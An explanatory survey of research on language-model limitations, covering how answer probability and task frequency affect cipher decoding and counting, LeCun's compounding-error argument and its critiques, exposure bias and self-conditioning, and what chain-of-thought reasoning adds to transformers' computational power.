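To vary the probability of the answers, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. These are GPT-4's scores when the correct answer was an original sentence or a shuffled one:

| Task | Original sentence | Shuffled sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
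| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode Pig Latin ("frog" becomes "ogfray") | 83% | 28% |

In the swapping task, the unlikely answers also came from unlikely inputs, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects. Rot-13 gives clearer evidence. Shifting a letter by 13 twice returns the original letter, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21% of them, so it did worse when the output was a string of improbable letters.

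To test counting, the researchers gave models 30 word lists of each length from 1 to 100. Models often did best on multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). The researchers also compared common numbers with the numbers one or two above and below them, which kept the average list length equal. GPT-4 was still much more accurate on the common numbers.

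GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. The difficulty of reversing an order doesn't seem to explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, and these two orders are mentioned about equally often.

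The probability of the input usually had little effect on accuracy. The main exception was birthdays, where GPT-4 was right for 99% of the most-mentioned public figures and 23% of the least-mentioned. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the model had to learn each one separately.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, covers five models. All but one did noticeably better on rot-13 than on neighbouring shifts. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method.

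Accuracy didn't always rise with frequency. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers sampled. They suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published, may have had a different mix of documents from the sample.

### When the model writes out each letter

In these experiments, models mostly answered without written steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings by writing each letter before giving the whole string. The strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Even when GPT-4 wrote out these steps, its accuracy varied from 26% on the least likely strings to 70% on the most likely.

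The written letters make the influence of the prior visible. A model that decodes S, T, A and Z may still answer "stay". If "staz" was correct, the change is an error, but if the Z was a mistake, the change rescues the answer. With a shift of 4, both happened:

| Correct answer | Letters right, final answer wrong | Letters wrong, final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 7 of 26 | 34 of 74 |
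| Nonsense string | 14 of 21 | 1 of 79 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so its failures on the cipher were not caused by an inability to do the arithmetic.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to write a long chain of thought (a series of reasoning steps) before its answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

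The effect of task frequency shrank the most. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of a list of words, but 3% at the much rarer task of using the second letters. The preview of o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list started with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 more accurately than a shift of 12, but only when the answers were less probable sentences.

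Answer probability still had a large effect. On rot-13, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The 47% was close to GPT-4's best score.

The number of tokens in o1's reasoning gave a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its token count. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more for the rare versions of the cipher and first-letter tasks, even though its accuracy on the common and rare versions was almost the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts hardly differed.

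The accuracy results are stronger evidence of a harmful bias than the token counts, because longer reasoning isn't necessarily a fault. A careful decoder that arrives at "a bridge of their owl" has good reason to check the letters again.

### Later tests with ciphers

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating task instructions automatically and tests it on shift ciphers. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini at its low setting. Models therefore seem to fail some rare tasks because they don't apply a method that they can follow when given instructions.

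In *CipherBank* (2025), 38% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on rot-13 involved names, and only 1% were failures of reasoning. Names are hard to guess from context, so knowing which sentences are likely gives little help in decoding them. Testing this explanation would require comparing the error rate for names with the rate for other words, which this breakdown doesn't include.

These models are much older than the ones people used to solve dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to decode the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps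 an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

These successes show that general-purpose models can now solve long, unusual problems that are rare in any training corpus, so they aren't limited to familiar tasks. McCoy and colleagues never claimed they were. The successes don't show whether the probability of the answer still affects accuracy, because nobody compared likely and unlikely messages in the same cipher.

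A strong prior also helps with breaking ciphers. McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use, but a codebreaker usually has to find the key. Trying shifts of 1, 2 and 3 on "fdw" gives "ecv", "dbu" and "cat", and the only reason to prefer "cat" is that it is a word. Military letters are written in ordinary language, so a bias towards ordinary language helps a model find the right key. To measure the bias, researchers could encipher two messages with the same key, one ordinary and one full of unexpected words, and compare how accurately the model deciphers them.

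The same bias can produce a fluent solution that the cipher text doesn't support, as it did when GPT-4 wrote Shakespeare. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, therefore considers it most important that a historical problem has a solution people can clearly prove or disprove. For a cipher, people can check whether one consistent key turns the proposed message back into the whole cipher text. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, credited Claude Fable 5.1 with solving a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a commenter linked to a refutation, and the solution remains in dispute.

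Schneier attributes AI's success on such problems to its strength at searching and testing. A model can also avoid the bias by writing a program to do the decoding, because the program shifts every letter correctly however unlikely the result is. McCoy and colleagues had already noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to help with them. This resembles the effect of rare training text, but human codebreakers also struggle when they have little related material.

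### Is next-token training the cause?

The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't depend on predicting text from left to right, as McCoy and colleagues say. They expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of its answers, and any system that learns from statistics to be sensitive to the frequency of its tasks. Their experiments don't test whether this holds for other training objectives, because all five models were trained mainly on next-token prediction.

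The way loss is averaged over tokens is a reason to expect the same result from other objectives. Suppose that one training token in ten million belongs to a decoded rot-13 message and one in a billion to a decoded message with a shift of 12. An improvement of 2 nats on each of these tokens lowers the average loss by 2 × 10⁻⁷ for rot-13 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the rarer cipher. A masked diffusion model, which fills gaps in any order, trains on the same documents in the same proportions, so the same improvement per token would also lower its average loss about 100 times more for rot-13.

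The experiments on reversed facts offer a hint of this, since the masked diffusion model LLaDA did much worse on questions with unfamiliar wording, but they didn't vary how common each wording was. A direct test would train left-to-right and masked diffusion models on the same text, with a controlled number of examples for each shift. If accuracy rose with the number of examples in the same way for both, the cause would be frequency in the data, not the order of prediction. Researchers also wouldn't have to guess what was in GPT-4's training data.

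People show similar effects. When they read "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. People also predict upcoming words, though they learn in many other ways, so the comparison is imperfect.

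Reinforcement learning could weaken the effects of both task frequency and answer probability, because developers can choose how often each task appears in training and can reward a correct answer however improbable it is as text. The results for o1 fit this explanation for task frequency, but much less well for answer probability. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show whether reinforcement learning caused the improvement, or why the effect of task frequency shrank so much more.

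## Whether small errors must ruin long outputs

A model that usually predicts the next token well could still fail at a long answer if one bad token spoils everything after it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and at that time also at Meta, expressed this concern as a formula in the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

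P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token output has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing no errors. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

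### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan's version also assumes that only one output is acceptable. Because the argument starts from an accurate predictor, it doesn't cover failures present from the first answer token, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task.

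Most questions have more than one acceptable answer. LeCun's version of the argument allows for this, so e is the chance of writing a token after which no continuation could give a correct answer, rather than the rate at which the model's tokens differ from a reference text. A mistake that the model could correct in a later sentence doesn't count toward e, so e may be far lower than the model's ordinary error rate.

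In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the others became more predictable as the text grew. If only 10 of 200 tokens carry a 1% risk of error, the answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

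But uneven risk doesn't help by itself. If the same ten tokens each carry a 20% risk, the average over all 200 is still 1%, and the probability of a correct answer is only 11%. The reply works only if the total risk grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the risk often does grow more slowly, because the number of difficult tokens in a task may level off.

### Errors that the model can repair

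Suppose that at each step an output is either on track or in error. An output on track goes wrong with probability e, and one in error returns to the right track with probability r. If xₜ is the probability of being in error at step t, then:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ(1 − r) + (1 − xₜ)e

x settles at e / (e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%. x reaches 4.7% within 20 steps and then barely changes, however long the output.

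At step 200, this output has a 95% probability of being on track, but the chance that it has never contained an error is still 13%. The 95% figure is the relevant one for a mathematical argument, which can be sound even if its writer withdrew a false step, while the 13% figure applies to a list of digits that nobody can revise. Miranda proposes comparing both models with measured success rates at different lengths, but reports no results.

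In the forum debate *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter points out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun's argument replies that the text still drifts away from human writing. If a model's text is less probable than typical human text by 0.01 nats per token, a sample of 1,000 tokens is less probable by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The post's author answers that each new step has to make sense, not reproduce a particular person's writing. This answer is convincing about the formula, but it leaves open whether a model can continue sensibly from text unlike its training data.

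### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on real text and generating from the model's own output. In a chess example from the forum debate, a model writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't, a mistake rarely found in chess books. The model then continues as if the capture had happened, and its later moves become nonsensical.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the problem to research on imitation learning by Kääriäinen in 2006 and by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions. A mistake can put the system in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow. Suppose the system has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step. If each mistake affects only one step, a 100-step task contains 0.1 wrong steps on average. If the first mistake ruins every later step, the average is 4.9. Doubling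 the task's length doubles the first average but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

Besides scheduled sampling, *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists two early remedies. One trains the model directly on a score for the whole output. The other, professor forcing, trains the network to behave the same way whether its input is real text or its own output.

Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found a limited loss of quality that didn't grow with the length of the preceding text, and the models often recovered from distorted beginnings. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors did accumulate and made the generated text worse, and that perplexity didn't show this because it measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is true text.

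Long outputs contain more errors even without exposure bias, so a good measure has to remove the ordinary error per token. *DistillLens* (2026) uses one that Arora and colleagues introduced, for a student model trained to match a teacher:

excess error = (R − lε) / lε

Here R is the student's total mismatch with the teacher when the student continues its own text for l tokens, and ε is its average mismatch per token when the earlier text comes from the teacher. If ε is 0.05 nats, 200 tokens should give a total of 10 nats, so a measured total of 13 would be a 30% excess. The effect is harder to measure in ordinary pretraining because human text has no teacher that can supply exact probabilities after a model's mistakes.

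*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared a student model's predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after a teacher's reasoning. The difference grew as the reasoning got longer. This is consistent with exposure bias but doesn't prove it, because even a perfect student would make different predictions after different texts.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use LeCun's assumptions to make a more optimistic point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete a task with probability s up to a length of:

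H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

One test of real models used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gives a number for each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model receives one word and must add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

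The error rate also rose during the task. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a mistake counted only on the turn when the model made it. To find the cause of the rise, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Unlike the difficulty with long inputs, it didn't diminish in larger models.

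Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, may occur even in a model that predicts text perfectly. In human text, a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums, so an exact next-token predictor would also make more mistakes after a history of errors. In exposure bias, by contrast, a model predicts badly because the text is unfamiliar. Lowering the next-token loss may therefore reduce exposure bias without reducing self-conditioning.

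Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the likely continuation, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have made each turn more independent. Keeping only the latest turns in the context also helped a model that didn't reason first, though this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

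Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to one unrepaired error in about 9,750 additions. These were the leading models of 2025, and the task is much simpler than most real work. The researchers also manually reviewed failed attempts on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

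### Failures that don't fit a constant rate

Other measurements also don't fit the formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks dropped sharply at lengths of about 10 to 300, faster than it would if errors were independent. These lengths are far too short for the context window to be the main cause. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses multiplication results in which accuracy fell from 59% with three-digit numbers to 4% with four-digit numbers. If the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits, a constant error rate per step would give 39% for four-digit numbers.

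The same work gives an example of slower decline. On questions that depend on one fact in a long text, most models did well up to 4,000 tokens. Their performance depended more on the number of facts they had to combine than on the length of the text.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, provides evidence on realistic tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its updated test contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

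METR's horizons measure task difficulty, not the number of tokens a model can write before it fails, so the results for individual tasks are more relevant to LeCun's formula. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have all successes or all failures. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore depended on the task rather than on an unlucky token.

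### Energy-based fine-tuning

Training on generated text is a direct way to address exposure bias. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do this without needing a test of whether the text is correct. Their model reads the start of a real text and writes several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation, and the real one, into a list of numbers called features. The reward for a continuation is:

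2 × (similarity to the real continuation) − 2 × (average similarity to the other generated ones)

The second term stops the model from writing the same typical continuation every time. Together, the terms train the model so that the average features of its text match those of real text. The method is called energy-based because adding a penalty for drifting from the original model gives its solution the same form as the energy-based models that Blondel and colleagues studied.

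The researchers compared it with other methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 100,000 programming questions:

| Further training | Next-token loss | Accuracy on coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4% |
| Next-token training | 0.289 | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for passing tests | 0.774 | 53.5% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.207 | 54.8% |

Energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower next-token loss than training on that loss directly. This makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret, because the model may simply have become better at predicting from true text. Showing how much of the gain came from the model handling its own text better would require a measure such as excess error.

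After next-token training, the mismatch in features grew with output length. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes this to poor calibration, but according to the full paper, some growth would occur even with a perfect model. Energy-based fine-tuning reduced the mismatch at every length tested, including those well beyond eight tokens. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and each update in energy-based fine-tuning takes longer than in next-token training.

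The finished model still writes one token at a time. LeCun instead proposes a system that would first search for a good answer in an abstract representation, guided by a score for the whole answer, and only then turn it into text.

### What accuracy, checking and restarts contribute

Even under LeCun's assumptions, results depend heavily on how a system uses its model. The table shows the expected results for a 200-token output with e = 0.01, assuming that any error is fatal unless a checker catches it and that checkers never reject correct text.

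| Method | Chance of a correct output | Expected tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 13% | 200 |
| One attempt with e halved to 0.005 | 37% | 200 |
| Up to ten complete attempts, with a perfect check of each | 76% | 1,139 |
| Perfect check every 20 tokens, repeating any failed part | 100% | 245 |
| The same, but the checker misses 10% of faulty parts | 80% | 239 |

Better next-token accuracy lowers e, and halving e roughly doubles the length of output a model can complete at a given success rate. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that leading developers have used larger models, better data and further training to lower e until models could handle the lengths people need. The main evidence for this hypothesis is that agents now routinely carry out many steps that people had to supervise in 2022.

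Reinforcement learning can lower e on the model's own text and raise r, because it rewards outputs in which the model corrects a mistake. The results with Qwen3 are consistent with this, but they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of removing earlier reasoning.

Checking tools help most when they can examine an unfinished output, as a proof checker or a program's tests often can. Models check their own work less reliably than these tools do. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

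Restarting helps only if there is a way to recognise a good attempt. A majority vote can do this if wrong attempts differ from one another, which Arbuzov and colleagues report is common. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, however, voting brought only a small gain. Restarting also requires that some attempts succeed, so it would have done little for GPT-5 on the one-third of METR's tasks that it failed in every run.

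## Reasoning in written steps

Checking and restarting use extra tokens, but on some problems a model needs extra tokens just to reach a first answer. A standard example is parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so a model can't guess it from part of the string.

### Parity in one pass and in eight steps

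The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 has five 1s. A transformer can find its parity in one pass by counting. Attention computes averages, so a head that weights all eight positions equally gets 5/8. If each position also carries its own number divided by eight, 5/8 matches position 5. A marker that is −1 at odd positions and 1 at even ones then shows that five is odd. This simplifies a two-layer construction from *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022).

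With written steps, the model doesn't need the count. In each pass it takes one more digit and writes whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even:

| Pass | Last written token | Next digit | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (counts as even) | 1 | odd |
| 2 | odd | 0 | odd |
| 3 | odd | 1 | even |
| 4 | even | 1 | odd |
| 5 | odd | 0 | odd |
| 6 | odd | 1 | even |
| 7 | even | 0 | even |
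| 8 | even | 1 | odd |

In pass 6, attention retrieves the sixth digit from the prompt, and the feed-forward part combines it with the "odd" the model has just written. The result, "even", appears near the top of the network, too late for the lower layers to use in the same pass. Writing it as a token makes it part of the input to pass 7, where every layer can use it. Eight written tokens therefore allow eight passes in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

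### What one pass can compute

A program could memorise the parity of all 256 strings of eight binary digits, so theorists study inputs of growing length and compare transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

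*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known limits. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision stays constant, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute parity.

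Parity is in TC⁰, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) examines how many layers a transformer needs to compute it. The paper proves that one layer is never enough by using average sensitivity, which is the number of digits whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 101 digits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity but only about 8 for a majority vote. As strings get longer, the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can't grow much faster than that of a majority vote. Two layers are enough under some unrealistic assumptions, such as position labels that depend on the length of the whole string. Four layers are enough with ordinary attention, a causal mask and labels that don't depend on the length.

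Other problems are probably out of reach in one pass, such as deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another, or simulating an arbitrary finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each token it reads). Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

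### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how this changes when the model can write intermediate tokens. The effect depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
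| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can decide, and nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, a class called P |

The proof for automata generalises the parity table. The model writes the automaton's state after each input token, and parity is the case with two states, odd and even. Finding the right input token at each step is hard because attention computes averages, and their denominators change as the text grows. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by normalising the averages so that equal position numbers match wherever the model computed them.

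Writing only a few tokens adds little. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound for the second row, under which a standard transformer that writes about log n tokens stays within TC⁰. Larger gains can take many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the graph problem takes about n² steps. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is around a million steps, as many as the number of tokens in Claude Fable 5.2's context window. They suspect that fewer steps may be enough.

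The constructions assume idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, a slightly altered normalisation step, and a context window with room for all the steps. The construction for the last row also assumes a mask that hides the current token as well as later ones. The upper limits hold without the idealised attention or the altered components. Even with polynomially many steps, a model couldn't solve Lin and colleagues' logical formulas in general unless P equals NP.

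All of these limits come from the architecture and hold for every setting of the parameters, so training the same network to fill gaps or earn rewards wouldn't remove them. Written steps get past the one-pass limit because autoregressive generation runs the network again for each token.

### Why parity is hard to learn without steps

A four-layer solution exists, but training won't necessarily find it. Transformers persistently struggle to learn parity on long strings, although older recurrent networks learn it easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to how fragile the solutions are. They prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity on long strings, even a tiny random change to its parameters produces an expected squared error of about 1 when the answers are coded as −1 and 1, the same error as always outputting 0.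 For a majority vote, the corresponding bound shrinks towards zero as strings get longer.

Solutions this isolated are hard for gradient descent to reach, and a solution for short strings tends to fail on longer ones. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, point out that this explains why written steps help even with problems in TC⁰. Each token in the parity table depends on only one digit and one earlier token, however long the string is, which makes the solutions much less fragile.

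This obstacle comes from the architecture and gradient descent together, and it too would remain under a different objective. The objective still matters, though, because next-token training can teach the steps only if they appear in the text.

### Learning from text that contains the steps

If the training text does contain the steps, even a very simple predictor can learn complex functions. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studies linear predictors, which choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier ones. A single weighted sum can't compute the parity of two bits, x₁ and x₂. But a linear predictor can do it by writing one extra bit:

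z = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2z ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

For the input 1 and 1, z is 1, so the second sum is 0 and the answer is 0. For 1 and 0, z is 0, so the second sum is 1 and the answer is 1. Any efficient computer program can be broken into simple threshold steps like these. Malach proves that for every such program there is a dataset of worked examples from which a linear next-token predictor efficiently learns to approximate the program's output.

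The theorem assumes inputs of a fixed length, a separate set of weights for each written token, and worked examples that some linear predictor reproduces exactly. It also assumes that the model always writes its most probable token. Under these conditions, a model that is accurate under teacher forcing is also accurate when it generates text. For example, suppose a solution has 100 tokens and the predictor for each is wrong on at most 0.01% of true prefixes. Then every prediction is correct on at least 99% of solutions, and for those the model generates exactly the true text.

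Learning from inputs and final answers alone is much harder. In one version of parity, only some digits count, and the learner has to discover which. With 100 digits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the number of steps gradient-based methods need grows exponentially with the number of digits. A linear predictor can learn the task efficiently from worked examples with about log n intermediate tokens, where n is the number of digits. If a more powerful predictor can take the parity of up to k digits at each step, about n/k tokens are enough, but each step becomes exponentially harder to learn as k grows.

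Malach also trained a network without attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using examples that spelled out every step of the calculation. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from a particular architecture. The result supports this for tasks whose steps someone can supply, but the difficulty shifts from learning to obtaining the data, and Malach acknowledges that collecting such long solutions may be costly or impossible.

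### When the answer becomes readable

If a model could work out the result before writing its reasoning, a probe might find the answer early. Xu, Yu and colleagues, in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks. Their probe was a small nonlinear network that predicted the final answer from the hidden state at each point in the reasoning. The table shows the models' own accuracy on five of the tasks:

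| Task | Chance | Qwen3-32B, direct answer | Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | Task-trained 7B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | 98.3% |
| Whether two nodes are on the same cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| School mathematics | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Common-sense questions | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 78.5% |

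In the parity problems, the models had to determine whether a given digit occurred an odd or even number of times among up to 100 digits. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.51 for both models. Right after the last digit, this rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model. The whole string was in the prompt from the beginning, so the models had the necessary information but hadn't turned it into an answer the probe could detect. A probe can miss information, but Qwen3-32B's direct answers were also at chance level, which suggests that it couldn't compute the parity in one pass.

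On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. (Whether the rest of the reasoning affects the answer is a question about faithfulness.) But on almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers when it had to respond directly. Xu and colleagues interpret the predictions as a rough impression from pattern matching rather than the result of a plan the model had already carried out internally.

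The difference in the next token may also contribute. In a direct answer, the next token is the answer, so the model uses the whole network to compute it. At the start of the reasoning, the next token is more likely to be an opening word such as "Okay", and the model can compute the answer later. Whatever the probe finds there may be left over from reading the question. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

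Other probes also found little foresight. For the task-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for later tokens. It fell less on parity and cycles, where the reasoning follows a regular format. A probe could predict the total length of the reasoning on parity, but that length follows directly from the length of the string. The probe did poorly on the cycle task, where the length depends on the path between the two nodes.

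The early guesses can still help decide when to skip reasoning. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip it whenever the probe was confident at the start. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### Efficient and inefficient reasoning traces

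There are usually many correct ways to write out a solution, and the shortest isn't necessarily the easiest to learn. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of writing out solutions to a shortest-path task. Each graph had up to seven layers of nodes, with a numerical weight on every connection, and the model had to find the path from start to end with the lowest total weight.

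In a small example, S leads to A at cost 3 and to B at cost 1. A and B each lead to C at cost 1, and C leads to the end, T, at cost 2. These are two valid reasoning traces, in which each line gives a partial path and its total cost:

| Line | Layer by layer | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S A 3 | S A 3 |
| 2 | S B 1 | S A C 4 |
| 3 | S A C 4 | S A C T 6 |
| 4 | S B C 2 | S B 1 |
| 5 | S B C T 4 | S B C 2 |
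| 6 | | S B C T 4 |

The layer-by-layer method, a form of dynamic programming, finds the lowest-weight path to C before going on to T. The depth-first method follows one path to the end, then has to redo the part from C to T when it finds a lower-weight path to C. On the study's graphs, layer-by-layer traces averaged 33 steps and depth-first traces averaged 58.

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on each kind of trace, using the same number of training tokens for each. The depth-first model found the shortest path in new graphs most often, even though it trained on about a third fewer graphs because its traces were longer. The layer-by-layer model came next, and a model trained on traces that explored in random order came last. When the models trained on the same number of graphs instead, the depth-first model's lead was larger. Models trained without traces failed to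 generalise to the larger graphs.

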